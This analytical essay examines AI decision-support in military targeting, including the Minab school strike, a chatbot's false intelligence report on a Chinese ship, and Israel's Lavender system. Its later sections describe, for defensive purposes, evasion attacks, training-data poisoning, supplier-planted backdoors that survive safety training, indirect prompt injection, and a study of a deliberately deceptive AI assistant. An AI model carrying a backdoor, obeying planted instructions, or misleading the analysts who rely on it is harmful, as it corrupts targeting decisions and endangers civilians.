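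Senator Tim Kaine describes the note somewhat differently. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why the department had ignored them, which implies that someone had seen the note. If the targeting staff never saw it, the remedy is to connect the two systems. If somebody read it and did nothing, connecting them would not help much, and the department would need a rule about who must answer such a note and by when. Kaine also asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to raise concerns and for others to review a target afterwards, which would cover both possibilities.

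Old satellite images, which news reports often blame, do not fully explain the error. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, but an image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence. To catch the error, somebody also had to look at the image and doubt its label. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) points out that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to suspect that part of the base had become something else.

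### Checks that commanders could skip

The base was probably, in military terms, a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that CENTCOM keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they would normally ask for computer vision software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so at Minab.

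A database entry can go unreviewed for a long time. AlterNet's *Officials say Trump relied on false intel to spin school bombing* cites a former senior defence official who told the Guardian that once a site is in the database, it might not be checked again until commanders consider a strike. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to the New York Times, they sometimes skip this when events move fast, as in the first days of a war.

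US doctrine also lets commanders order target vetting but doesn't require it. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether that review included formal vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts prompting users to re-verify outdated intelligence, but that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that one source thought the cause was obvious within days.

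The alert and the 2019 note failed as safeguards for different reasons. Commanders never received the note, which could have shown them that this particular building had changed. They did receive the alert, but it showed only that the data was old, and they went ahead. If CNN's sources are right, better connections between databases would have gotten the note to commanders, but they would still have been willing to strike targets that their own software had marked as unverified.

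The military had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 required planners to map where civilians were before an attack and to analyse the risk to them. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. That is plausible, but nobody can say whether ten people would have found this one school among so many targets.

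Kaine's letter also says that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Repeated review sounds reassuring, but its value depends on where the reviewers look. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong, and that each target goes through four checks, every one of which catches 80% of the errors it sees. If the checks are independent of each other, the share of errors that survive is:

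0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

On average, 0.016 wrong targets would get through, or about one for every 60 such lists. Now suppose that only the first reviewer looks at fresh evidence, while the other three compare the target with the same database that contains the mistake. They will find that everything matches. The surviving share is then 0.2, and two wrong targets get through. The file carries four signatures but has had only one real check. (These figures are invented. Nobody has published the real ones.)

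Another check comes after the strike and can still protect later targets. A battle damage assessment has three stages, and Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week and indicated US responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this third stage by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead together. They also said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, while other commanders who could have used the information were still launching strikes.

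### What is known about the AI's part

Investigators considered whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake. Officials told the New York Times in March that this was unlikely, and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. They said Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

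Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems can. The point is fair as a claim about what software could do, since Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses and an internet search would have turned it up. But Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had submitted their report, and software of this kind was already in use at CENTCOM. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and the error at Minab was in a written label, but they are a reason not to assume that the software would have caught it.

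Later reports give Maven a larger role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, though "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to drawing it on a map. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

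This does not contradict the officials who blamed old data. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility. In that case the error came from the database, but the software may have made it more persuasive. An officer who sees a site near the top of a ranked list may take the ranking as independent confirmation, even though it is based on the same outdated entry.

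David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but we learn little from that, because the human would have been looking at the same label. It would be more useful to know whether Maven ranked the site, which data it used, and whether the officer who approved the strike saw the alert about its age. Software logs might well contain all three answers, but in late October the Pentagon still had not published its report.

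The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information and must do more to update planned targets before a strike.

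These changes would probably have helped at Minab, where public information about the school was easy to find. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst may catch an error while the wrong entry stays in place for the next user. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the alerts that existed in February, so more alerts will help only if somebody has to act on them.

### The Chinese ship

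The second case began with a chatbot. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources.

The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that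 source's opinion of how China would have reacted, though boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous.

Accounts of the discovery do not make clear whether the person who found the error was the one who had made it. The Jerusalem Post writes that an analyst at special operations command found that AI had generated the report, and then refers to a chatbot used by "the analyst". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, attributes the discovery only to "officials". The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because ordinary review worked, although very late, if a second analyst checked the original material, but the military was relying on luck if the author happened to have second thoughts.

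CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying and did not say where it was headed. CENTCOM did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. It is also unclear from the accounts what material the chatbot had. It may have misread a cargo document, which a good analyst could catch by checking the document, or it may have guessed from very little information, in which case there may be no document to check.

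Once the analyst put the chatbot's answer into a report, others in the military received it as intelligence. The sailors preparing to board the ship trusted a report from their own side, much as the officer on Vincennes trusted the voices around him. The published accounts do not indicate that readers knew a chatbot had identified the cargo. US agencies have standards for describing sources, but these help only if the analyst names the chatbot and readers notice.

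Boarding a ship takes hours of preparation and involves many people, any of whom might ask how the military knows what is on board. The missile strike at Minab required only coordinates. The claim about the ship was also new and alarming, which gave people a reason to look into it, whereas the entry for the school was one of a great many routine ones. Officials discredited the report on the ship after forces had begun to prepare but in time to stop the boarding, while the school's entry lasted for years. One near miss is not enough to show that alarming claims generally get better scrutiny.

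### How speed thins review

The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Suppose that 20 reviewers must check 1,000 targets in a day, and each works a 12-hour shift. The time available for each target is:

20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

That assumes nobody stops to eat, talk to a colleague or answer the phone. If one target in ten needs a full hour, the other 900 get a little over nine minutes each. If two people must check every target, each has 7.2 minutes per target.

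The figure of 20 comes from Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, who reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 tactical decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

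With 2,000 people on the same shifts, the time available would be 24 hours per target. That comparison is unfair to Maven, since many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days moving data between systems, which software does better. But some of them would also have known a particular region or noticed that two maps disagreed. The staffing gain measures how much a cell can process, not how many wrong targets the smaller cell would fail to catch. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the eliminated work was unnecessary.

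The short time per target does not fully explain Minab either. The base had been on file for years, so some of the checking could have been done before the first day. Even on that day, 14.4 minutes would have been enough for a reviewer who thought of doing an internet search, which takes only a minute or two. Haste forces people to drop some checks, and they naturally drop those that rarely find anything. CNN's sources describe commanders doing this with the alerts about old data.

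Working with a chatbot may make people less careful even when they have time. Defense One describes Wharton research, published in January 2026, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender", a stronger form of the automation bias that the aircraft experiments measured.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation that human review had become a formality comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

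According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred of these people by hand, found Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use early in the war. After that, officers did not have to examine the data behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm the person was a man, and that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

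If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking a person's sex would remove the women, since the armed groups' fighters are men, but would miss every man Lavender had wrongly marked. In the earlier formula, c would be close to zero for most of the errors that mattered.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It also says its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law and Israeli directives.

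The two sides disagree partly about words, since a database that scores people could match both descriptions, but mainly about whether officers examined the evidence for each person before a strike. The military's statement describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they say they did under pressure, so both could be accurate. The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how a whole army behaved, but they are first-hand, and a written procedure is weak evidence against them. Records of how long officers spent on each file and how often they rejected one would be much stronger evidence for either side.

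The alleged errors in the Lavender and Minab cases also had different sources. At Minab, people had entered a label that was once correct and then failed to update it. According to +972, Lavender's errors came from the software's inferences about people, so even a perfectly maintained database would not have removed them.

### Rules on human judgement

The main US policy on this subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials must also test these weapons thoroughly, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

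The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it lets the meaning of "appropriate" depend on the circumstances. A more serious limitation here is that it covers weapon systems, which do not include software that proposes a target or a chatbot that describes a ship's cargo. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer complies with the rule because a person selected the target, so the strike on Minab could have complied fully with the directive.

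British policy is a little broader. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon as it operates, or only setting the limits within which it acts. JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, covers the ministry's use of AI in general, so it should also apply to decision-support systems. Neither document specifies how much time a reviewer needs or how old the intelligence behind a target may be.

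The US Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is mostly concerned with speed, on the argument that the United States must not fall behind China. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and a memo announcing the strategy described giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. According to the Jerusalem Post, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government now use different tools under different orders and safety standards. The analyst with the chatbot was doing more or less what the strategy encourages, and some of the barriers Hegseth promised to eliminate may be checks.

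The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether the intelligence came from a person or a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to do so. However, the word "feasible" leaves room for dispute. A commander might argue that carefully verifying every target was not feasible on the first day of a war, although the attacker chose that day and had years to prepare.

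### Is a human in the loop enough?

Critics of the human-in-the-loop standard can point to Minab, where many officers shared responsibility for verifying the data and each could reasonably suppose that another had done it. The same thing happened in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

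Those who defend the technology blame understaffing and poor verification for such errors. The CIA made its mistake without a language model, and its director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was stretched thin. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes the scholar Anthony King's similar complaint that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored how armed forces organise themselves around it.

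The defenders are probably right about the origin of the Minab error, but this does little to support the idea that human approval makes these systems safe. If the people in the chain let the error through, adding a person at the end is not much of a safeguard, whether or not AI is involved. The defenders' argument applies much less well to the Chinese ship, where a chatbot made the original mistake, though a person chose to put it in a report.

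Some targeting experts would like more automation, such as software that checks every target against public maps and refers anything odd to a person. This seems worth doing because it would bring in evidence from outside the official database. The broader hope that AI makes targeting safer for civilians has less support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early US experiments in Somalia, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which rose after AI was introduced. However, the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so AI may not have caused the rise.

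AI can also increase the number of wrongful strikes without making any mistakes of its own, by letting a force strike faster. If 1% of the entries in a target database are wrong and nobody catches them, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong site a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. The slower force has weeks to correct its list as it goes, and after the first bad strike it can stop and look for similar errors. Without such corrections, the faster force may finish its list sooner but hit no more wrong sites over the whole war.

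The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary objects that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A rule that applies before the strike would be even more useful. Targeting software could withhold from commanders any fixed site whose intelligence is older than, say, a year until an analyst has attached a recent image and signed for it. Commanders would dislike this, and some real military targets would escape attack in the opening hours of a war because nobody had updated their files. Commanders could prevent most of these misses by updating the files before the war, at least if their own side chooses when it starts.

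## How an enemy can attack the team

There are no reports that anyone planted the wrong label on the school in Minab. But an enemy could try to cause such a mistake by tampering with the sensors' input, the data that trains a model, the model itself, the text it processes, the radio link, or the officer's judgement.

A person in the team changes what these attacks achieve. An attack on a lone machine succeeds once the machine produces the wrong output. In a team, the person may see that the output makes no sense and stop it, or may give it authority by passing it on, as happened with the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship.

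### How officials sort the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the standards agency NIST, is the usual reference for classifying attacks. It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Attacks happen either during training or once the system is in use, and the attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing.

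An attacker may try to violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. In a targeting cell, an integrity attack might make the software label a launcher as a bus. An availability attack would make the software too slow or error-prone to use, and a privacy attack would reveal what data it learned from. Generative systems have a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the system's output.

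An earlier edition had a simpler list of evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse attacks. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, Vassilev warned that some theoretical problems in securing AI remained unsolved and that anyone who denied this was "selling snake oil". The 2025 edition is still in use, and a 2026 US government notice in the Federal Register on securing AI agents refers readers to it.

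The Department of Homeland Security has a study of adversarial AI, meaning attempts to manipulate or exploit AI systems. *Partner AI Publications*, a list from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the study as an introduction to the concepts and an exploration of future threats, risks and mitigation strategies. The study is meant to help the department develop a "risk-informed approach". NIST's classification instead covers the attacks that researchers have studied most and that work now. A department that buys equipment to last for decades needs to know about both current and future attacks, but claims about future ones are harder to check.

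NIST's list of attacks leaves out accidents and ordinary hacking. Leaving out hacking matters a good deal in practice. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that if an attacker can get into the network, cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. A headquarters that prepared for every attack on NIST's list could still lose its target data to someone with a stolen password.

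### What the sensors see

An enemy can make a classifier mislabel objects by building decoys or changing how a vehicle looks, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion. In well-known cases, altered images have caused classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs and have made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

Some of these changes fool only the machine. A person still sees a stop sign, so an officer who opens the image has a good chance of catching the error. Plywood launchers can also fool people, and a second look at the same photograph may confirm the mistake, so the officer needs different evidence, such as a radar image or a report from someone nearby. Feeding several kinds of data into one model offers limited protection, because Vassilev and colleagues found that an attack on just one kind can still mislead the combined model.

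A commercial detector of fraudulent web pages shows how a team can catch evasion. When its models had low confidence in classifying a page, the system passed it to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 such pages and identified 100 as attempts to evade detection, mostly through simple image edits. Analysts would have looked at about 46 pages for each deceptive one. However, a fraudulent page that the models misclassified with high confidence would never reach an analyst.

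Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on altered images with the correct labels, although this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Some models have mathematical guarantees, but these cover only limited changes to an image or do not scale well to large networks. Many other defences have failed, including 13 that one group of researchers got past.

Attacks may also work less well in the field than in a laboratory. Lifeboat Foundation's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), a description of a programme on battlefield AI, notes that researchers typically test attacks under controlled conditions. Dust and distance could make an enemy's altered paintwork less effective, but they could also weaken the defence.

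### Training data and supplied models

Poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and developers usually notice because its test scores fall. Selective poisoning affects only a few targets. With a backdoor, the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain marking on a vehicle.

Backdoors make it particularly hard for officers to calibrate their trust in a model. After months of correct labels, officers conclude that the model is reliable, which is true except for the vehicles the enemy wants it to mislabel. By the time a trigger appears, the officers may have mostly stopped checking the labels.

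Real poisoning cases have involved systems that kept learning after their release. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016, less than 24 hours after releasing it, because users had corrupted it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. A targeting system that learned from officers' decisions could have a similar weakness, because every false label an officer approved would go back into the system as a correct example.

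Developers can restrict who changes the training data, record where each item came from, and remove examples that look different from the rest. Removing odd examples works better against an attacker who has altered a large share of the data than against one who has made a few careful changes.

Most armed forces buy large models instead of training their own, so they also depend on the supplier's security. An intruder at the supplier, or the supplier itself, could put a backdoor in a model before delivery. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive both additional training by the customer and further safety training. They call designing models that withstand such attacks "a critical open problem". Buyers can often audit ordinary source code, but they may have no comparable way to find a weakness in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

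A digital signature can prove that nobody altered the model after it left the supplier, but not that the model was clean to begin with. Buyers can also search the model for triggers, though many search methods assume a trigger of a fixed form. Comparing the model's output with that of an unrelated system could also help.

### Text and files

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. An attacker who can plant text in a web page, email or report may therefore be able to give the model instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the analyst's computer, because the analyst or the software gives the model the text.

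Researchers have used such text to make models summarise sources incorrectly, hide certain sources, and leak private information. An analyst who asks for a summary of three hundred reports would have trouble noticing this, because the summary may still read well even if the model leaves out an important report. Published accounts attribute the report about the Chinese ship to a chatbot's mistake, but an adversary who got the right document to the analyst involved might have produced much the same report on purpose.

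Defences include filtering instructions out of outside material, labelling that material as untrusted, and training models to prioritise their owner's instructions. None of these stops every attack, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed, for example by using separate models with different permissions. A model that reads foreign documents should not also be able to edit the target database. Analysts can also check the original documents behind any claim that somebody might act on, but this is practical only if the summary identifies those documents.

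An attack can do more harm when the team includes an AI agent, because the agent can act on what it reads. According to the Federal Register notice, NIST researchers have demonstrated the risk of hijacking. If an agent reads a planted instruction and carries it out before anyone reviews it, the team loses the benefit of including a person. Requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to undo would restore some of that benefit, as long as that person can see what prompted the action.

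### The communication link

Drones and robotic ground vehicles usually depend on radio. An enemy can jam the signal, listen to it, or insert false reports about where a vehicle is and what it has found. Jamming is obvious to the operator. False reports can be more dangerous because the display seems to work normally, so a commander may send vehicles or a strike to the wrong place.

Encryption and authentication make false messages harder to insert but do not stop jamming, so each vehicle also needs an agreed response to losing contact, such as holding its position or returning. Operators can compare reports from several vehicles and check a vehicle's stated location against its video. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of cross-checking into a simulated team and treats the ground vehicles as the easiest members to attack because of their radio links.

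### The person

An enemy can also target the analyst directly, with bribes, threats or a false friendship. The usual protections, which are much older than AI, are security training, support for staff under pressure, and a second person's review of important decisions.

A newer method is to manipulate the person through the machine. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes how a plausible but hostile explanation can keep a user's trust high even when the advice is wrong. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied 75 students in 25 teams and found that a hostile AI assistant lowered the teams' scores.

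An assistant's explanations are a poor defence by themselves, since whoever controls its advice may control the explanations too. A person also needs independent evidence and needs to find out later whether the advice was right. An intelligence analyst may wait months to learn that a report was wrong, or never learn it. An assistant could become much less reliable in that time without the analyst noticing.

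### Planted tests in a simulated team

Wan and colleagues studied how a team might detect that an enemy has compromised one of its members. In their simulation, ground vehicles with cameras search for objects, an AI model classifies the pictures, and a human analyst helps when the model's confidence is low. A command centre assigns the work. They assume that an attack can compromise any vehicle, model or analyst, but that the command centre is secure.

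The command centre gives each member a trust score based on how often its results match those of the others:

trust = (matching results + 10) ÷ (total tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

Here t is time, so the score also declines slowly with age. If the score falls below 0.3, the command centre sets a "bait task", which looks like ordinary work but has an answer that the centre already knows. For example, a vehicle might have to photograph an object planted for the test. If the member passes, its score returns to 1. If it fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the model or replaces the analyst.

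Wan and colleagues compared four schemes, running each 100 times. The full DASH scheme had bait tasks, repairs and a shared picture of the mission. The second had no bait tasks and started repairs as soon as trust fell too low. The third also lacked the shared picture, and its AI model could not request help from the analyst. The baseline had no trust scores or repairs.

According to the paper's abstract, DASH kept mission success at about 80% under high attack rates, eight times the baseline. The rest of the paper is less consistent. The results section gives about 70% at the highest attack rate, with the baseline below 10%, while the conclusion gives about 60% and a sixfold improvement. A figure of over 80% does appear for a more moderate attack rate of 0.4, with the members at their most vulnerable:

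| Scheme | Approximate mission success |
|---|---|
| Full DASH | over 80% |
| No bait tasks | 60% |
| No bait tasks or shared picture | 20% |
| Baseline | 10% |

The largest gain, about 40 percentage points, comes from adding the shared picture and letting the model consult the analyst. Bait tasks add a little over 20 points more. If the simulation is a fair guide, ordinary cooperation between members contributes more to security than the deception the paper is named for. The full scheme takes more resources to run, about 50% more according to the results section and 20 to 30% more according to the conclusion.

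The simulation's results depend on attack odds that nobody measured on a real team. Wan and colleagues assumed that an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI model and 5% against the analyst. In the test above, they raised these odds to 60%, 40% and 20%. The ranking of the four schemes is more believable than the percentages, but even the ranking partly reflects the design, since the baseline cannot repair a compromised member.

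The pictures were also very unlike military ones. Wan and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, to recognise cars, trucks, people, animals and trees. CIFAR-10 has no categories for people or trees, and they do not explain which images they used for those.

The simulated enemy does not learn from the defence. By the formula, a member that never agreed with the others would take about 23 tasks to fall below 0.3. One that agreed half the time would take more than 500, unless something else prompted a test. A model with a backdoor could also pass a bait task that did not contain its trigger. Wan and colleagues plan to add adaptive attackers and to run trials with real vehicles and operators.

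Real operators may be the hardest part to predict. DASH immediately replaces an analyst who gets a test picture wrong. An honest analyst who mislabels 5% of pictures would have about a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 tests. A unit that worked this way would lose many loyal people, and the rest might become too nervous to say when a picture is unclear.

### When fear of attack does the harm

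An attack can succeed even if the team catches every planted error. *Position* (2025) argues that people base their trust in an AI system mainly on its performance, so an attack that causes errors also makes the system seem unreliable and leads people to stop using it. The paper bases this argument on earlier research on trust, not on attacks on military teams, but it fits what is known about algorithm aversion.

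In the earlier example of a very accurate machine, 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, and the officer's changes raised the total to about 38 errors. Suppose an enemy causes 5 more errors and the officer hears about it. The officer becomes so careful that they catch all 25 errors, but they also overturn 10% of the 975 correct results. The team now makes about 98 errors, even though none of the enemy's false labels got through.

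That much caution may be justified for proposed strikes, but ignoring warnings of incoming missiles could be disastrous. An enemy may even prefer a visible attack to a hidden one, since a rumour that someone has tampered with the warning system is easy to spread.

The same fear can affect whole organisations. America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants US agencies to use more AI agents, blames the agencies' hesitation partly on a risk-averse culture. It quotes NIST's AI centre as saying that security concerns "hinder adoption today". ExecutiveGov also reports official concern that hijacking, backdoors and poisoned data could slow adoption. But an agency that keeps an agent away from its files because nobody can fully prevent prompt injection may be making a sensible decision. Showing that the agency is too cautious would require comparing the agent's risks with those of the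 method it would replace, including the errors that tired people make.

Commanders can limit the damage by making their warnings specific. A warning that the classifier mislabels one type of truck in footage from one camera helps officers check the right results more carefully, whereas "Do not trust the classifier" encourages them to ignore everything it produces. Officers also need to know when the problem is over. After a repair, the unit could test the software on known examples, including the vehicles that fooled it, and show officers the results. The tests would have to continue, because an enemy who has lost one way of fooling the classifier will probably look for another.

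## How teamed systems can worsen a crisis

Two states in a crisis can end up in a war that neither wanted, even if nobody tampers with a sensor or plants text in a report, the officers on both sides are honest, and the software works about as well as its makers promised. This can happen through escalation, the rise in force or threatened force as each side responds to the other.

### Two staffs and a strait

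Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes an imaginary crisis in the Western Pacific. Software that combines satellite images, radar and electronic emissions detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait and raises an alert about a possible missile deployment. Other software repositions missile defences and generates options for striking first. Within minutes, political leaders have a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, though nobody is certain what the fleet is doing.

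Watson describes only one side, but the danger is easier to see if the other side has similar equipment. The other side's software detects the first side's missile defences moving. A state would want those defences in place before starting a war, so the software reports a possible attack. Commanders send their missile launchers out of garrison to protect them. The first side's satellites then detect the launchers on the road, which seems to confirm the original alert. Every move has been defensive, but each side now has evidence that the other is preparing to attack.

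Human staffs were misreading each other in this way long before AI, but software speeds up the exchange. One that once took two days, with a night's sleep and some phone calls in between, might take an hour. Watson worries most that the time between warning and response shrinks while the uncertainty stays the same. Leaders who believe delay could be fatal may then see restraint as irrational. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, also warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to address.

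Automated moves can be particularly hard to interpret. If a program repositioned the batteries because a score passed a threshold, no commander may have intended anything by it, but analysts on the other side will probably look for an intention.

More automated alerts also mean more false alarms. Suppose each side has 20 warning programs, and each program raises one false alarm every 100 days on average. Over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, each side would average between two and three false alarms. Officers might dismiss them in a quiet month, but during a crisis they have reason to take them seriously, and the other side can see them respond.

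Officials can also become more confident than the evidence warrants as an alert moves up the chain of command. Suppose software estimates a 90% chance that a fleet is loading missiles, and that such loading precedes an attack one time in five and an exercise the rest of the time. The chance of an attack is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. A hurried leader who sees "90%" on the first page of a brief may not notice that it refers only to the loading.

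Watson argues for this account without testing it, and few past cases could test it. The false report about the Chinese ship involved an overconfident staff, but officials caught the error before China had anything to respond to.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubts

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from new Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning on, but he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction instead. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

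Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. He also said he had never been certain. Petrov therefore contributed mostly knowledge from outside the satellite system, along with a willingness to act on it.

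Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world. That may be too strong, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar confirmation. But US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it was fortunate that his superiors' response was never tested.

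Some invented numbers show why the radar mattered so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 100, and the satellites would certainly detect one but also produce one false alarm a year. Suppose too that radar would confirm a real attack 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm 1% of the time.

| What the officer knows | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | about 1% |
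| Alarm, and radar shows nothing | about 0.05% |
| Alarm, and radar confirms it | about 49% |

Even when both systems indicate an attack, the chance that it is real is no more than 50%. If a crisis makes a real attack ten times as likely, the same two readings imply a chance of about 90%, so a false alarm is most convincing when leaders already expect war.

### Would an officer today have the same grounds for doubt?

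An officer in Petrov's position today might have less reason to doubt a warning. If software merges satellite and radar data into a single score, the officer may not be able to see that the radar has detected nothing. Petrov distrusted his system because it was new, but most people would trust a system after ten years of correct results. A language model might also supply a plausible reason for an attack with only five missiles, such as an attempt to kill the leadership before the main strike.

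Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming specialist and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

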